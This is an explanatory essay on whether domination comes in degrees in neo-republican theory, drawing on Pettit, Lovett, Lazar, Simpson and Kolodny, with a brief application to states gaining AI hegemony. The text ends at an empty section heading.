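# Whether domination comes in degrees in neo-republican theory

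## What domination is, and why its degrees matter between states

Neo-republicanism is a school of political philosophy whose adherents hold that a person is unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in that person's choices at will, even if the interference never comes. They call this condition domination. The idea descends from ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant the relation of a master (*dominus*) to a slave, and where the slave's opposite was the *liber*, the free citizen who needed nobody's permission to act. Seventeenth-century English writers and eighteenth-century American and French revolutionaries adopted it. Despite its name, the republican tradition did not depend on hostility to kings. The philosopher Philip Pettit told the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, that most English thinkers in the tradition had come to think after 1660 that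 doing without a king was not all that important.

Slavery is the extreme case of domination. Most power over others is more partial, such as an employer's over a worker, a government's over a citizen, or a large country's over a small neighbour. A theorist who starts from slavery therefore has to explain how domination can be greater or smaller, and how much protection against it is enough.

### The kindly slaveholder

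A slave might have a gentle, rather gullible master who lets the slave do almost anything. The law entitles the master to use the whip whenever he likes, but he never does, and the slave might go for years without receiving an order. Neo-republicans say the slave is still unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continued permission.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, makes this idea precise with a single choice among options X, Y and Z, each of which the chooser is able to take. Another agent *interferes* by removing one of the options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent can remove an option by force or just by controlling an agenda. Penalties count as replacement. If a worker will now lose her job for speaking out, the option of speaking out and keeping her job has been replaced by one of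 speaking out and losing it. Offering a reward is different if the recipient can refuse it, because, as Pettit (2024) points out in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, such an offer adds an option and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

*Domination* is subjection to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent uses it. Power is *uncontrolled* when its holder can use it more or less at will, without an external check. Older texts call such power "arbitrary", which has caused some confusion because the word suggests caprice or bad reasons. Pettit means only that the power is unchecked. In an example of his that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses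 her that evening, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because she set the terms. A kindly master does not interfere but still dominates, because only his own good nature restrains him, and he could abandon it at any time.

The main rival view equates freedom with non-interference, so people are free to the extent that nobody actually obstructs their choices. Its best-known statement is Isaiah Berlin's lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin pictures a free choice as a row of doors that must all be open, including the ones the chooser has no wish to go through. Pettit accepts the image but adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut any door at his own discretion, because such a doorkeeper would be in charge however many doors were open.

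Several awkward results follow if freedom depends only on how much others interfere, and not on their power to interfere. The slaves of a mild master count as freer than the slaves of a cruel one. A slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so avoids trouble, becomes freer. A colony that an empire has governed with benign neglect loses freedom at independence if its new government passes more laws than the empire did. Most people would grant that the mild master's slaves are better off, but fewer would call them freer, and neo-republicans appeal to that reluctance.

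Since William Paley in 1785, critics have argued that non-domination is only an obscure name for *secure* non-interference. The standard reply is that the slaves of an exceptionally kind master may be fairly secure against interference, but they still have a master. This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't show that interference is harmless in itself. Few people would want to live in a community that regulated every detail of their lives, even if nobody could bend its rules at will. Most neo-republicans therefore give some weight to non-interference, either as a separate good or as something that affects how much use people can make of their freedom.

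Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, did most to recover this older idea of liberty from Roman and early modern texts, and Pettit turned it into a systematic political theory. Frank Lovett argues that public, reliably enforced rules can be enough to control power, whereas Pettit wants the people subject to the power to share in controlling it. Cécile Laborde, whose *Critical Republicanism* appeared in 2008, is closer to Pettit on that point. Lovett also disagrees with both about what republicans owe to foreigners. He argues (2016) that republicans should be cosmopolitans about economic justice, while Pettit and Laborde think such duties are weaker abroad than at home. They all hold that domination lies in the power itself and not in what its holder does with it, so the remedy is to limit the master's power through laws, institutions and norms, rather than to make him kinder.

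### Private power, public power and the free person

Roman republicans distinguished *dominium*, the domination of one private party by another, from *imperium*, domination by the state. Husbands have held this private power over wives, as have landlords and creditors over people who depend on them. Pettit's usual modern example is the employer who may fire workers at will. Even if such an employer lets his staff say what they like at election time, they still need his permission.

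A state can curb private domination with family law, employment law, criminal law and a welfare system that spares the poor from having to beg for favours, but doing so gives it a great deal of power of its own. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) imagines a benevolent colonial government or despot that protects its subjects from one another so well that they escape private domination completely. Yet the ruler treats them well only because it wishes to, so it dominates every one of them. Pettit's remedy is a state whose members together control how it treats them.

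Neo-republicans also distinguish the freedom of a choice from the freedom of a person, and much of the dispute over degrees depends on this distinction. Control over a single choice varies in degree. Whoever holds it may face serious consequences for using it or none, may hold it for an afternoon or for life, and may be able to block an option or only make it slightly harder to choose. Pettit told Mounk that American workplaces contain a lot of domination, but that it is neither as wide nor as deep as a slave owner's. Width is how many choices the power reaches (its extent), and depth is how exposed people are within that range (its intensity).

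Being a free *person* is a status that depends on the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in a society and that all its members can enjoy at the same time. The usual examples are speech, religion, association, movement, occupation and ownership. The requirement that everyone can enjoy them together excludes a liberty to take whatever one wants, since two people could not both exercise it over the same thing. It also excludes a liberty to address an assembled crowd whenever one likes, because if everyone did so at once, nobody would enjoy the liberty. The list changes with culture and technology, so Roman citizens would have drawn up a different one.

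In Pettit's theory, people are free persons when they have adequate protection in the basic liberties, equally with everyone else. Protection is adequate if they pass his eyeball test, meaning they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Two free persons may still fare differently in particular choices, as when one travels by private plane and the other by bus. Pettit treats personal freedom as a status rather than a total of undominated choices for two reasons. A total would undermine the traditional idea that free people are *equally* free, and there is no obvious way to compute it, since control over a choice varies along several dimensions.

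Neo-republicans treat freedom as a matter of degree, but Pettit also sets a threshold for being a free person. He writes that in contemporary versions of the Roman idea any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom in some measure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism describes people as more or less free rather than simply free or unfree. The scale and the threshold are compatible, just as an exam can have both marks and a pass mark. The threshold matters because, Pettit says, the domination of a choice may always be bad to some extent but becomes indubitably objectionable when it amounts to the domination of a person in the basic liberties.

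### From persons to states

Republican writers described whole peoples as having masters long before anyone worked out a theory of mastery. When the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, in the 1760s, it declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists had what Pettit calls a "kindly boss". Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that a power that can compel people to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last.

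A state can occupy the slave's position because it is an agent of a kind. It pursues goals, acts on judgments about its circumstances and makes commitments, so it has options that others can interfere with. *The Domination of States* (2016) uses *international* domination to mean the domination of states as corporate agents. But Pettit assumes that if the domination of a collective matters, it matters because of its effect on the people inside it, and he holds that whoever dominates a state thereby dominates its citizens.

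Advanced artificial intelligence gives all this a new application. Suppose that one state, or a bloc it leads, gained such a lead in AI that no other state or coalition could effectively check it. Call this position *AI hegemony*. Someone who objects to it as domination has to meet the following argument:

1. Powerful states already dominate weaker ones.
2. Governments and publics tolerate this.
3. AI hegemony would differ from the present situation only in degree.
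4. So whoever tolerates the present situation has no principled ground for rejecting AI hegemony.

Each step of the argument relies on some view of how to measure domination and how much protection is adequate.

Many republicans would grant that powerful states already dominate weaker ones. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, argues that individuals can be free from domination only if all nations become equally powerful or all submit to a global sovereign that shields the weak from the whims of the strong. Neither condition holds today. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* looks past open force to hegemons that other states accept. It draws on republican theory to argue that calling such powers "benevolent" because they enjoy a good deal of consent risks playing down their coercive side.

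How much the premise establishes depends on how domination is measured. If any ability to make another state's options worse counts, nearly every country dominates several others, and the premise is true but uninformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses this as the problem of "cheap domination". An evil that nobody can escape is hard to complain about. The entry also recounts Andreas Schmidt's case of two evenly matched gunslingers in a lawless place, either of whom could kill the other. Schmidt says that they dominate each other. If he is right, equal power, the first of Wood's two remedies, would not by itself free states from domination. A stricter measure would count only power that a state can use with little loss to itself or opposition from others. The premise would then need evidence about particular pairs of states, and it would be false of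 some of them.

Saying that governments and publics tolerate this domination (2) could mean that they think weaker states already have enough protection, as one might think a worker with a strong union and a fair labour court has enough protection against an employer. It could also mean that they think the protection is inadequate but accept it because every remedy looks worse or unachievable. Pettit seems to hold the second view. He says that the actual world falls far short of his ideal of free peoples who do not dominate one another, yet he takes a world of separate states as given because no state has much to gain from giving up its territory unilaterally. The two attitudes may commit people to different things, and telling them apart requires a standard of adequate protection between states.

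The claim that AI hegemony would differ only in degree (3) doesn't specify what it would have more of. A hegemon might reach into more of other states' choices, face fewer consequences for interfering, or hold its advantage for longer, and these need not increase together. On Pettit's theory, a difference of degree can also cross an important threshold, which the word "only" rules out. Protection varies by degree, but a person who has slightly too little of it is not free. A difference of degree in the power of states could therefore, in principle, change the status of the people who live under it. Whether it would in this case depends on where the threshold lies and how much protection those people have now.

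Conclusion (4) also requires the assumption that no principle could justify accepting a certain amount of domination and refusing a larger amount. To resist the conclusion, a neo-republican would have to set a threshold and justify it without simply following the existing distribution of power. The eyeball test is an attempt at this for citizens of a single society, who share laws and local standards of what counts as good reason for fear. States share much less, so a defender of the argument can say that any threshold for domination between them will only reflect how much domination the person setting it is already used to.

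## The ways in which one relationship can dominate more than another

Anyone setting a threshold for domination has to know what varies in degree. Pettit's definition in *Republicanism* (1997) already makes domination a matter of degree. As *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes it, one person has dominating power over another "to the extent that" they have the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain of the other's choices. The capacity to interfere, its arbitrariness and the range of choices affected can each vary. An employer may be able to interfere easily or only with difficulty. He may answer to nobody, or to a tribunal for some of what he does. He may be able to interfere in most of a worker's life or only in her working hours.

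### Extent and intensity

Pettit (2010), in *Liberdade como antipoder*, a Portuguese translation of his 1996 article "Freedom as Antipower", describes complete domination first and then lesser degrees. Someone dominates another person completely if he can interfere with impunity and at will. *With impunity* means that he faces no consequences for interfering, because the victim cannot hit back, no authority punishes him, and he owes nobody an explanation. *At will* means that he can interfere whenever he likes, without waiting for an event that entitles him to. Pettit thinks some slave-owners and despots had such power but it is unlikely in most settings.

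Below that extreme, he places a husband who can beat his wife and expect at most a mild rebuke from the neighbours, an employer who can fire people on a whim with hardly any embarrassment, a teacher who punishes pupils on flimsy pretexts, and a jailer who makes prisoners miserable and barely tries to hide it. Each faces slightly more resistance than the despot, so their power is less *intense*, though still considerable.

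Domination also varies in *extent*, the range of activities it covers. A husband may dominate his wife only at home, and her employer may dominate her only at work. Pettit says extent matters because it is better to be dominated in fewer areas of life than in more, and in marginal activities than in central ones. These reasons can conflict. Power over whether someone may leave the country covers one important choice, while power over the details of her office dress covers dozens of minor ones. Calling both considerations "extent" makes them look like one quantity, and later writers have found it useful to separate them.

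In *Sommario per punti*, the summary of *Republicanism* printed with its Italian edition, Pettit (2000) also treats the intensity of domination as a combination of factors. It depends on how serious the interference would be, how easily the power holder could carry it out, and how arbitrary it would be.

Pettit also applies the terms "intensity" and "extent" to freedom, in slightly different senses. Freedom as non-domination becomes more intense as other people lose their power over a person, and more extensive as the natural, cultural and legal limits on what she can do recede. A woman with no master who lives in a mountain village with no road out has intense freedom of small extent. Building a road would extend her freedom without releasing her from anybody's power. Pettit says there are several reasons to give intensity priority over extent. He also holds that maximizing non-domination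 requires people to enjoy it with equal intensity but not in equal extent, so his republic can allow considerable inequality in wealth.

Pettit, in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, a 2006 reply to the philosopher Christopher McMahon, corrected a phrase that would have removed the scale altogether. McMahon had written that a person enjoys freedom as non-domination "if and only if" he is more or less immune to arbitrary interference. Pettit remarked in a footnote that he would sooner say "insofar as" or "to the extent that", since those wordings allow for degrees of freedom. (He had not always been so careful. The 1996 article uses both formulas within a few lines of each other.)

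The difference matters for policy. Suppose a new law makes it expensive, though still possible, to dismiss workers without cause. On the "if and only if" view of freedom, the law does not make a worker any freer unless it makes her immune to such dismissal. On the "to the extent that" view, each cost the law imposes on the employer somewhat reduces his domination of her. Pettit takes the second view in the same reply, saying that the ability to interfere comes in degrees, depending on the difficulties and costs the interferer would face.

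By 2024 Pettit was calling the extent of a free person's protection its *breadth* and the intensity of that protection its *depth*. His list of five ways in which control over a single choice can vary includes two less obvious ones: whether the person who holds the power ever uses it, and how agreeable he finds intruding on others.

The last of these seems to conflict with the neo-republican claim that a master's kindness leaves his slaves as unfree as before. If a distaste for intrusion reduces a master's ability to intrude, then a squeamish master's slaves are somewhat less dominated than other slaves. Neo-republicans can probably best resolve this by distinguishing a master who *cannot* bring himself to use the whip from one who merely prefers not to. Only the first is less able to intrude. The two would be hard to tell apart in practice, so a slave would be unwise to count on having the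 first kind of master.

It is also unclear whether using a power makes it greater. A slave whose master whips him is worse off than one whose master never does, but on the neo-republican view the additional evil is interference, and the domination may be the same. So some of the differences on Pettit's list may not be differences in how dominated someone is.

### From a scale to a status

All of this varies by degree, whereas being a free person is a yes-or-no status. *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* (Beaumont 2019) reconstructs how Pettit gets from one to the other using *agency-freedom*, the degree to which a person's choices are protected from other people's interference. This protection must cover interference that did not happen but could have, had she or somebody else chosen differently. A person is free to choose between X and Y to the degree that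 she would be protected in choosing either. She is a free *person* if her agency-freedom is broad and deep enough that nobody dominates her.

How much agency-freedom a person needs to be free depends on how much other people have, because protecting one person can leave another exposed. If the law protects Ann well against Bob but does little to protect Bob against Ann, Ann can interfere with Bob and he can do little about it. Pettit therefore adopts what he calls the equality assumption, that to be a free person, someone needs only as much agency-freedom as everybody in the society could have equally.

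Suppose that protection is measured from 0 to 10, and that Ann and Bob's society could arrange its laws to give Ann 9 and Bob 3, to give each of them 6, or to give each of them 4. No arrangement could give both of them more than 6, so the line is at 6. Under the unequal laws, Bob falls below the line, and Ann's surplus is her power over him. If both have 4, they are equals, but neither has reached the line, because other laws would have protected them both better.

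Pettit could have set the threshold for freedom higher. Beaumont describes an "inequality assumption" on which a free person needs *more* than the equal share, so that nobody can be free without dominating somebody else. In its strongest form, only a master with slaves would count as free. Pettit rejects this assumption because he wants an ideal that everyone can share. That is a good reason, but it is a moral one, so knowing everyone's exact degree of protection would not be enough to determine the threshold.

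The equality assumption also does not settle whom to count. Beaumont notes that citizens could enjoy equal protection among themselves while that protection rests on their domination of people in other societies. These citizens would count as free persons if only their own society were considered, but as something closer to masters if the people they dominate were included.

Pettit's more recent wording calls for *adequate* protection, which also seems to require less than the greatest equal amount. In the 2026 paper, Pettit says that people can have adequate protection without absolute legal insulation from one another. They may not need protection against trivial penalties, and the prospect of being ostracized may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour. On this wording, Ann and Bob might both be free at 4, if 4 is adequate. A society would then have no duty on this ground to protect its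 members better, even if it could.

Keeping the scale separate from the status also helps describe what happens to dominators when they lose their power. Pettit says that a fair law *conditions* freedom, meaning it limits the choices in which people can enjoy it, but that only domination *compromises* it. Beaumont sides with John Stuart Mill, who wrote of a "barbarian liberty" of taking people's lives and property at one's discretion. On this view, a law that stops a despot from plundering his subjects takes away some of his freedom of choice and some of his agency-freedom, but he remains a free person like everybody else. This seems the more natural description. When Ann goes from 9 to 6, she loses something, but it doesn't follow that she is now unfree or that her loss is regrettable.

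### Four ways for a relationship to get worse

Lazar (2021), in *Micro-domination*, asks what would have to change for a given relationship to become more dominating. His general account is close to Pettit's but adds that leaving the relationship must be costly for the victim.

A relationship can become harder to leave. Lazar's example is a stay-at-home wife whose skills become less marketable with every year she spends out of the workplace. Divorce would harm her more as time goes on, so she has more reason to stay. This can happen without any change in the law or in her husband's character, and without his doing anything. Neither of Pettit's terms captures this very directly. One could say that her husband's power has become more intense because she can less easily escape it, but the cause is that her alternatives have worsened, not that he can do anything new.

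One relationship can dominate more than another because the dominating party's power is stronger, which is the simplest case of what Pettit calls intensity. If a legislature weakened the laws against domestic violence, a husband would no longer risk criminal penalties for certain kinds of assault, and he could enforce his will more freely.

Domination can also extend to more choices. A landlord may have the legal right to evict a tenant for withholding rent or using illegal drugs, but not for reading books or cooking food that he dislikes. Without that protection, the tenant would need his permission for much of her domestic life, although the worst he could do to her, eviction, would be the same.

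Finally, the choices can become weightier. The manager of a chemical plant decides what protective clothing a worker wears. Safety rules limit him to options that give her some protection. If the government lowers the standards, he can send her to work without any, which would expose her to serious harm. Lazar therefore separates the weight of the choices from their number, which Pettit combined under "extent". Judging each choice separately can miss a serious loss, however, since many trivial choices can add up to one, as in what Lazar calls micro-domination.

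These axes are harder to separate in practice than in definition. The weakened domestic-violence law strengthens the husband's power and also extends it to a weightier matter, his wife's physical safety. Lower standards at the chemical plant give the manager an option that is both additional and more dangerous. The strength of an employer's threat to fire a worker depends almost entirely on how badly losing the job would hurt her, so the threat is weak if she has three other offers.

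The last case suggests that a relationship's degree of domination may not be a simple sum of its scores on the axes. Lazar counts a relationship as domination only if leaving it would involve some loss, so a manager with sweeping powers over workers who could leave without any loss would not dominate them. Adding the scores would still give him a high total because of his powers, while multiplying them would give him zero, which fits the definition better. Lazar's examples do not require either method, because they only involve judging whether things have become worse than they were.

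His four axes also leave out how far the victim controls the power, even though his definition includes it. This control varies too, since a works council that can veto the manager's decisions gives the staff more of it than one he only has to consult.

### Dependency, imbalance and arbitrariness

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett argues that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which somebody else wields arbitrary power over them. He uses three variables: how dependent the weaker party is on the relationship, how unequal the parties' power is, and how arbitrary that power is. Dependency is roughly Lazar's cost of leaving. For Lovett, power becomes less arbitrary as effective public rules constrain what the stronger party may do.

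It is less obvious that the imbalance of power needs its own variable. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, sets out a tempting argument that it makes little difference whether a theory starts from unchecked power or from unequal power. If Bob can interfere with Ann as much as she can with him, he can threaten to retaliate, which checks her power and so makes it non-arbitrary. A definition that mentioned only arbitrariness would therefore already require unequal power.

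The argument works when each party can retaliate. Two shopkeepers who can each ruin the other by cutting prices have good reason to leave one another alone. It works much less well for the evenly matched gunslingers Schmidt describes, because whoever shoots first may kill the other and so prevent retaliation. Their power is equal and largely unchecked. A measure that multiplied domination by the imbalance of power would give the gunslingers a score of zero, which is hard to accept, while one based only on arbitrariness might give them a high score. Pettit takes a middle position in his 2006 reply to McMahon. He grants that giving people the means to retaliate would reduce everyone's ability to interfere, but warns that they might waste a great deal of effort in an arms race.

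Lovett wants to measure domination because he wants to minimize it. In *Domination and Distributive Justice*, Lovett (2009) argues that this aim commits one to some form of unconditional basic income. His variables help explain why. A worker with an income that nobody can withdraw loses less by leaving a bad employer, so she is less dependent on him, even if his powers inside the workplace stay the same.

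The book generalizes this into a theory of justice. In a passage quoted by the Basic Income Earth Network, Lovett says a society is just to the extent that its basic structure minimizes "the expected sum total domination" of its present and future members, counting each member's domination equally. Lovett condemns only avoidable domination, so a society can be just without eliminating all domination.

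Minimizing total domination is a different aim from Pettit's equal status. A reform might reduce the domination of each of a hundred factory workers by one unit and increase that of a single live-in servant by fifty. The total would fall by fifty, so the reform would be an improvement by Lovett's formula. Counting members equally does not prevent this, since it means only that a unit of domination counts the same whoever suffers it. On Pettit's view, if the reform pushed the servant below adequate protection, she would no longer be a free person, however much the workers gained.

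Minimizing a sum also requires quantities that can be added. One has to know how much worse off the servant is than before, in the same units as the workers' gains. BIEN reports that Lovett himself finds the best level for a basic income "a more difficult problem than one might expect".

### Whether the axes yield a single ranking

The difficulty arises with only two relationships and two axes. In an invented example, power P covers 10 of a person's choices, with an exposure of 0.9 in each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete power to interfere at will and with impunity. Power Q covers 60 choices, but with an exposure of only 0.2. Exposure here means how free the holder of the power is to interfere, not how likely he is to do so, since a kindly master would score close to zero on likelihood.

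Multiplying the number of choices by the exposure gives each power a score. The kind of choice also matters. If P concerns where the person lives and whom she marries, and Q concerns how her office is run, one might count each of P's choices three times.

| | Choices covered | Exposure | Score with equal weights | Score if P's choices count threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 27 |
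| Q | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | 12 |

Q dominates more if all choices are weighted equally, but P dominates much more under the threefold weight, although neither power itself has changed. The order reverses once P's choices count for more than one and a third times as much as Q's (12 divided by 9). Someone who put intensity before extent, as Pettit recommends, would probably rank P as worse without any multiplication, since 0.9 is higher than 0.2. But Pettit offers that priority as guidance for promoting freedom, and it would be rash to treat it as a formula for ranking any two powers, because a very slight difference in exposure should not outweigh an enormous difference in range.

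Even the number of choices depends on how they are described. Pettit points out that some liberties lie "downstream" of others. Someone free to communicate what she thinks is also free, within the same limits, to convey particular messages, so a list of basic liberties needs only the general one. No comparable rule settles how finely to divide the choices in somebody's office. If the 60 choices under Q were really 20 choices described in unnecessary detail, Q's score would fall from 12 to 4, and P would score higher even with equal weights.

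This is a version of what Pettit calls the problem of measurement, and he mentions other republicans' attempts to solve it, including those by Ingham and Lovett and by Côté. Pettit himself falls back on a status, but that still requires some comparison. Somebody has to decide whether a person's protection is broad and deep enough, and one person may have very deep protection over too few choices while another has shallow protection over many.

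The thesis *Measuring freedom, and its value* argues that unless the extent of someone's freedom can be measured, ordinary talk of free persons being freer than slaves will turn out to be false or meaningless. But that comparison requires much less than a full measure of freedom. A slave suffers more for trying to leave than an ordinary employee does. Her master is less constrained than an employer, and he has power over more of her choices, including what happens to her body and her children. No weighting of these facts could make the employee more dominated than the slave.

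One way to compare two relationships overall is to score each on every axis, with higher scores for worse domination, multiply each score by a positive weight and add up the results. If relationship A scores higher than relationship B on every axis, A's total is higher whatever the weights are, because every axis adds a positive amount to the difference between the totals. The same holds if one multiplies the scores together, as long as they are all positive, and it holds if A is worse on some axes and equal on the rest.

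An ordering of this kind is *partial*, because it ranks some pairs but leaves others, such as P and Q, unranked until someone weights the axes. People who disagree about the weights still have to accept its rankings, as long as they agree on the axes and give each one some weight.

A greater range of choices shows by itself that one power is worse than another only if it includes every choice the other power covers. Suppose that a power R covers all ten of P's choices and five others, with an exposure of 0.95 throughout. R is worse than P however much or little each choice matters. A power over fifteen different choices at 0.95 might not be worse than P, because those fifteen could all be trivial.

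Lazar's examples are well suited to a partial ordering because each compares a relationship with an earlier version of itself. If the wife's job prospects decline and everything else stays the same, she is more dominated than before, and we can say so without weighing the difficulty of leaving against the range of her husband's power. Many political reforms can be assessed in the same way, but others have opposing effects. A government might make it very hard to dismiss migrant workers but also tie their visas to their current employer. Each worker is then safer in her job but less able to leave it. Whether she is less dominated overall depends on how the two effects compare, which a partial ordering does not determine.

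Pettit and Skinner reached a similar position on a related question, whether interference without domination is as bad for freedom as domination without interference. *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple* (Pettit 2002) lists the four possible combinations of interference and domination. Pettit and Skinner agree that having neither is best and having both is worst, and disagree only about the two in between. Pettit considers domination without interference, the condition of the kindly master's slave, worse than interference without domination, the condition of a citizen under fair laws. On his reading of Skinner, the two are equally bad. They can agree about the extremes without settling the middle cases, and neither had to assign numbers to the combinations.

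People can also extend a partial ordering by agreeing roughly about weights. One person might think that where someone lives and whom she marries matter twice as much as how her office is run, and another five times as much, but both would say that P dominates more than Q. Somebody who put the figure at 1.2 would disagree with them both, and would have to explain why marriage matters so little.

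## Whether unlikely or merely possible interference counts

The scores for powers P and Q measured how free their holders were to interfere, not how likely they were to do so. Many critics of neo-republicanism would include likelihood. Suppose that Carla's landlord, who can evict her whenever he likes, grows fond of her, while Dana's landlord loses the right to evict anyone without a court order. Both women are now less likely to lose their homes. A neo-republican would say that only Dana is less dominated, because Carla's landlord can still evict her whenever he likes.

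On this view, a power shrinks only when its holder becomes less able to use it or faces worse consequences for using it. Dana's landlord now needs a judge's agreement, and a heavy fine or a rent strike might also have restrained him. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, quotes Pettit's rule that only external checks can contain domination. These checks must remove the option of interfering, replace it with another, or put it "cognitively off the menu". Pettit makes an exception for inner obstacles that actually disable someone, such as a phobia. This exception would cover the master who cannot bring himself to use the whip.

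### Actual, possible and probable interference

Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson, in *Freedom from Fear* (2007), distinguish three ways of deciding which interference bears on a person's freedom. An *actualist* counts only interference that in fact obstructs what she chooses to do. A *possibilist* counts any interference others could carry out, however unlikely. A *probabilist* counts possible interference in proportion to its likelihood.

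Goodin and Jackson favour probabilism, which weights possible interference by its likelihood, because it avoids the problems of both actualism and possibilism. Under actualism, danger alone doesn't reduce freedom, so someone who walks home unharmed along a street where thieves rob every second passer-by would count as no less free than someone on a safe street. Possibilism may make her unfree everywhere and for ever, because other people could always do her some harm.

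Pettit replied in *Freedom and Probability* (2008) with a two-by-two table that combines a person's possible choices with the possible dispositions of someone with power over her. In this invented version, a slave can stay at home or visit her sister, and her master's mood varies.

| | Master in a generous mood | Master in a hostile mood |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses to stay at home | She stays | He can send her out |
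| She chooses to visit her sister | She goes | He can keep her in |

Suppose a woman wants to stay at home and her master, feeling generous, does not obstruct her. For an actualist such as Thomas Hobbes, this is enough to make her free. Berlin also requires that she would be unobstructed if she wanted to go out, since otherwise she could free herself from any restriction by training herself to want only what her master allows. Pettit argues that, by the same reasoning, she must also be unobstructed if her master stops feeling generous, since otherwise she could make herself free by flattering him. Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, calls these two unwelcome results "liberation by adaption" and "liberation by ingratiation".

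If the master is seldom hostile, a probabilist would discount the right-hand column, where he is hostile. But few people would discount the bottom row, where the slave wants to see her sister, on the grounds that she seldom wants to.

The probabilist can answer that the rows and columns differ. The choice is hers, which is what freedom consists in, whereas her master's mood is just part of her surroundings, like the weather. But neo-republicans deny that another person's will is like the weather, so the table probably won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share their view. Simpson notes how much can depend on wording here. "She will not interfere, but she could" suggests the republican's conclusion, and "She could interfere, but she will not" suggests the opposite one, though both sentences report the same facts.

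Pettit's view still gives probability a large role, because no law can make interference impossible. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that protection should instead make non-interference as probable as it can be, whatever the power holder wants and however likely he is to want it. Let *h* be the chance that he will want to interfere, and *q* the chance that he will interfere if he wants to. If he never interferes without wanting to, the overall chance of interference is *h* × *q*. A probabilist measures unfreedom by that product, while Pettit is concerned with the conditional probability *q*.

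In an invented example, a kindly master has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile this year, and nothing would stop him if he did, so *h* is 0.01 and *q* is 1. A spiteful man in a well-governed town has an even chance of wanting to hurt the woman next door, but the police, her locks and the prospect of prison would stop him 98 per cent of the time, so *h* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.02. The slave and the neighbour each face a 1 per cent chance of interference, so a probabilist has to say that the two men reduce freedom equally. On Pettit's view the master has far more power, and that power would shrink only if *q* fell.

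Someone who has no power over a person today may also acquire it later. Pettit is a probabilist about that possibility, and he calls his whole position "bounded probabilism". In *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Bryan (2021) describes it as the view that republicans must be possibilists about agents who already have the power to interfere and probabilists about agents who might come to have it. Carla's landlord therefore counts in full, however mild his temper, while the danger that a worse landlord will buy the building next year counts only to the extent that the sale is likely.

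### Good will and outside checks

Pettit holds that neither kindness nor moral conviction removes domination. In a passage that Simpson quotes, he says that even someone who has become convinced that interfering would be wrong still dominates, because that person may come to prefer interfering anyway, out of weakness of will or malice.

Pettit allows in his 2026 paper that people under another's power have two grounds for concern. One is the chance of interference, which matters less as interference becomes less likely. The other is that somebody has power over them, which remains a concern however small that chance is. A master's good will reduces only the chance of interference. This distinction is reasonable, though it means that the degree of someone's domination may be a poor guide to how her life will go.

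A harder objection is that outside checks also depend on good will. A law against assault restrains a violent husband only if neighbours report him, officers come and a court convicts. Moen cites two critics who make this objection. Keith Dowding points out that criminals often get away with their crimes, and Matthew Kramer points out that enforcement always depends on officials' motives and on citizens' willingness to report what they see. If a wife has to rely on a police officer's sense of duty, it isn't obvious why that is better than relying on her husband's kindness.

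Part of the answer is that a check has to be external to the person it restrains, but not to every human will. The husband cannot remove the officer's sense of duty by losing his temper. The officer also answers to superiors, who answer to courts and voters. A wife who depends on many people who can correct one another is better placed than one who depends on a single man. But this arrangement protects her only while some of those people are outside the group that needs restraining, and critics have asked what happens when that group includes everyone.

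### The objection that domination is inescapable

Pettit relies on the people to control the state through their readiness to resist it by voting, protest and, as a last resort, revolution. Simpson replies that a people strong enough to restrain a state is also strong enough to overpower any one of its own members. Since nobody else could stop them, only their self-restraint protects that member, and Pettit says self-restraint is not enough.

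Simpson argues from the example of a slave with three masters. No master can overpower him alone, but any two can. If one is ready to attack and the other two refuse to join out of kindness, the slave plainly depends on those two. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated if all three are kind, because he would still be wise to stay on good terms with them all, and still only their good will protects him.

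He gives a real counterpart from rural India, where villagers have within living memory lynched Dalits, members of the castes once called "untouchable", for drawing water from a well that higher castes also use. In a village where everybody had come to reject caste, a Dalit could draw water without fear. But only the villagers' convictions would have changed, and Pettit does not accept convictions as a check.

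One way to avoid this problem would be to say that domination requires a single agent whose change of mind would be enough for interference to happen. Niko Kolodny suggested a similar test on the republicans' behalf, without endorsing it. Under this test, an agent has power over someone if the interference would happen once that agent decided on it, with everyone else's will held fixed. If all three masters are kind, none of them has power over the slave by this test.

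Simpson answers that the test misses powers that people have only together. Holidaymakers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer by linking arms in a chain, though none of them could do it alone. It would be wrong to tell the swimmer's family that nobody can save him because the chain has not formed yet. Similarly, if a missile launch requires three officials to turn their keys at the same instant, they can launch it together but not alone. Revolutions also depend on collective power, so Pettit needs such powers himself. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, describe the resulting dilemma. If the mere possibility of acting together gives a group an ability, countless groups dominate everyone, but if it doesn't, republicans lose their account of how the people control officials.

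Simpson concludes that republicans should stop requiring external control. People could then be free while relying on the civic virtue of those around them, as older republicans believed.

Kolodny widened the objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023). He argues that any set of individuals or organizations could in principle form a single will. If everyone else in the world united against one person, they could surely overpower her. So if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, she can never escape it. Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about being placed below another person in a hierarchy, which a person can escape.

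### Powers that exist and powers that might

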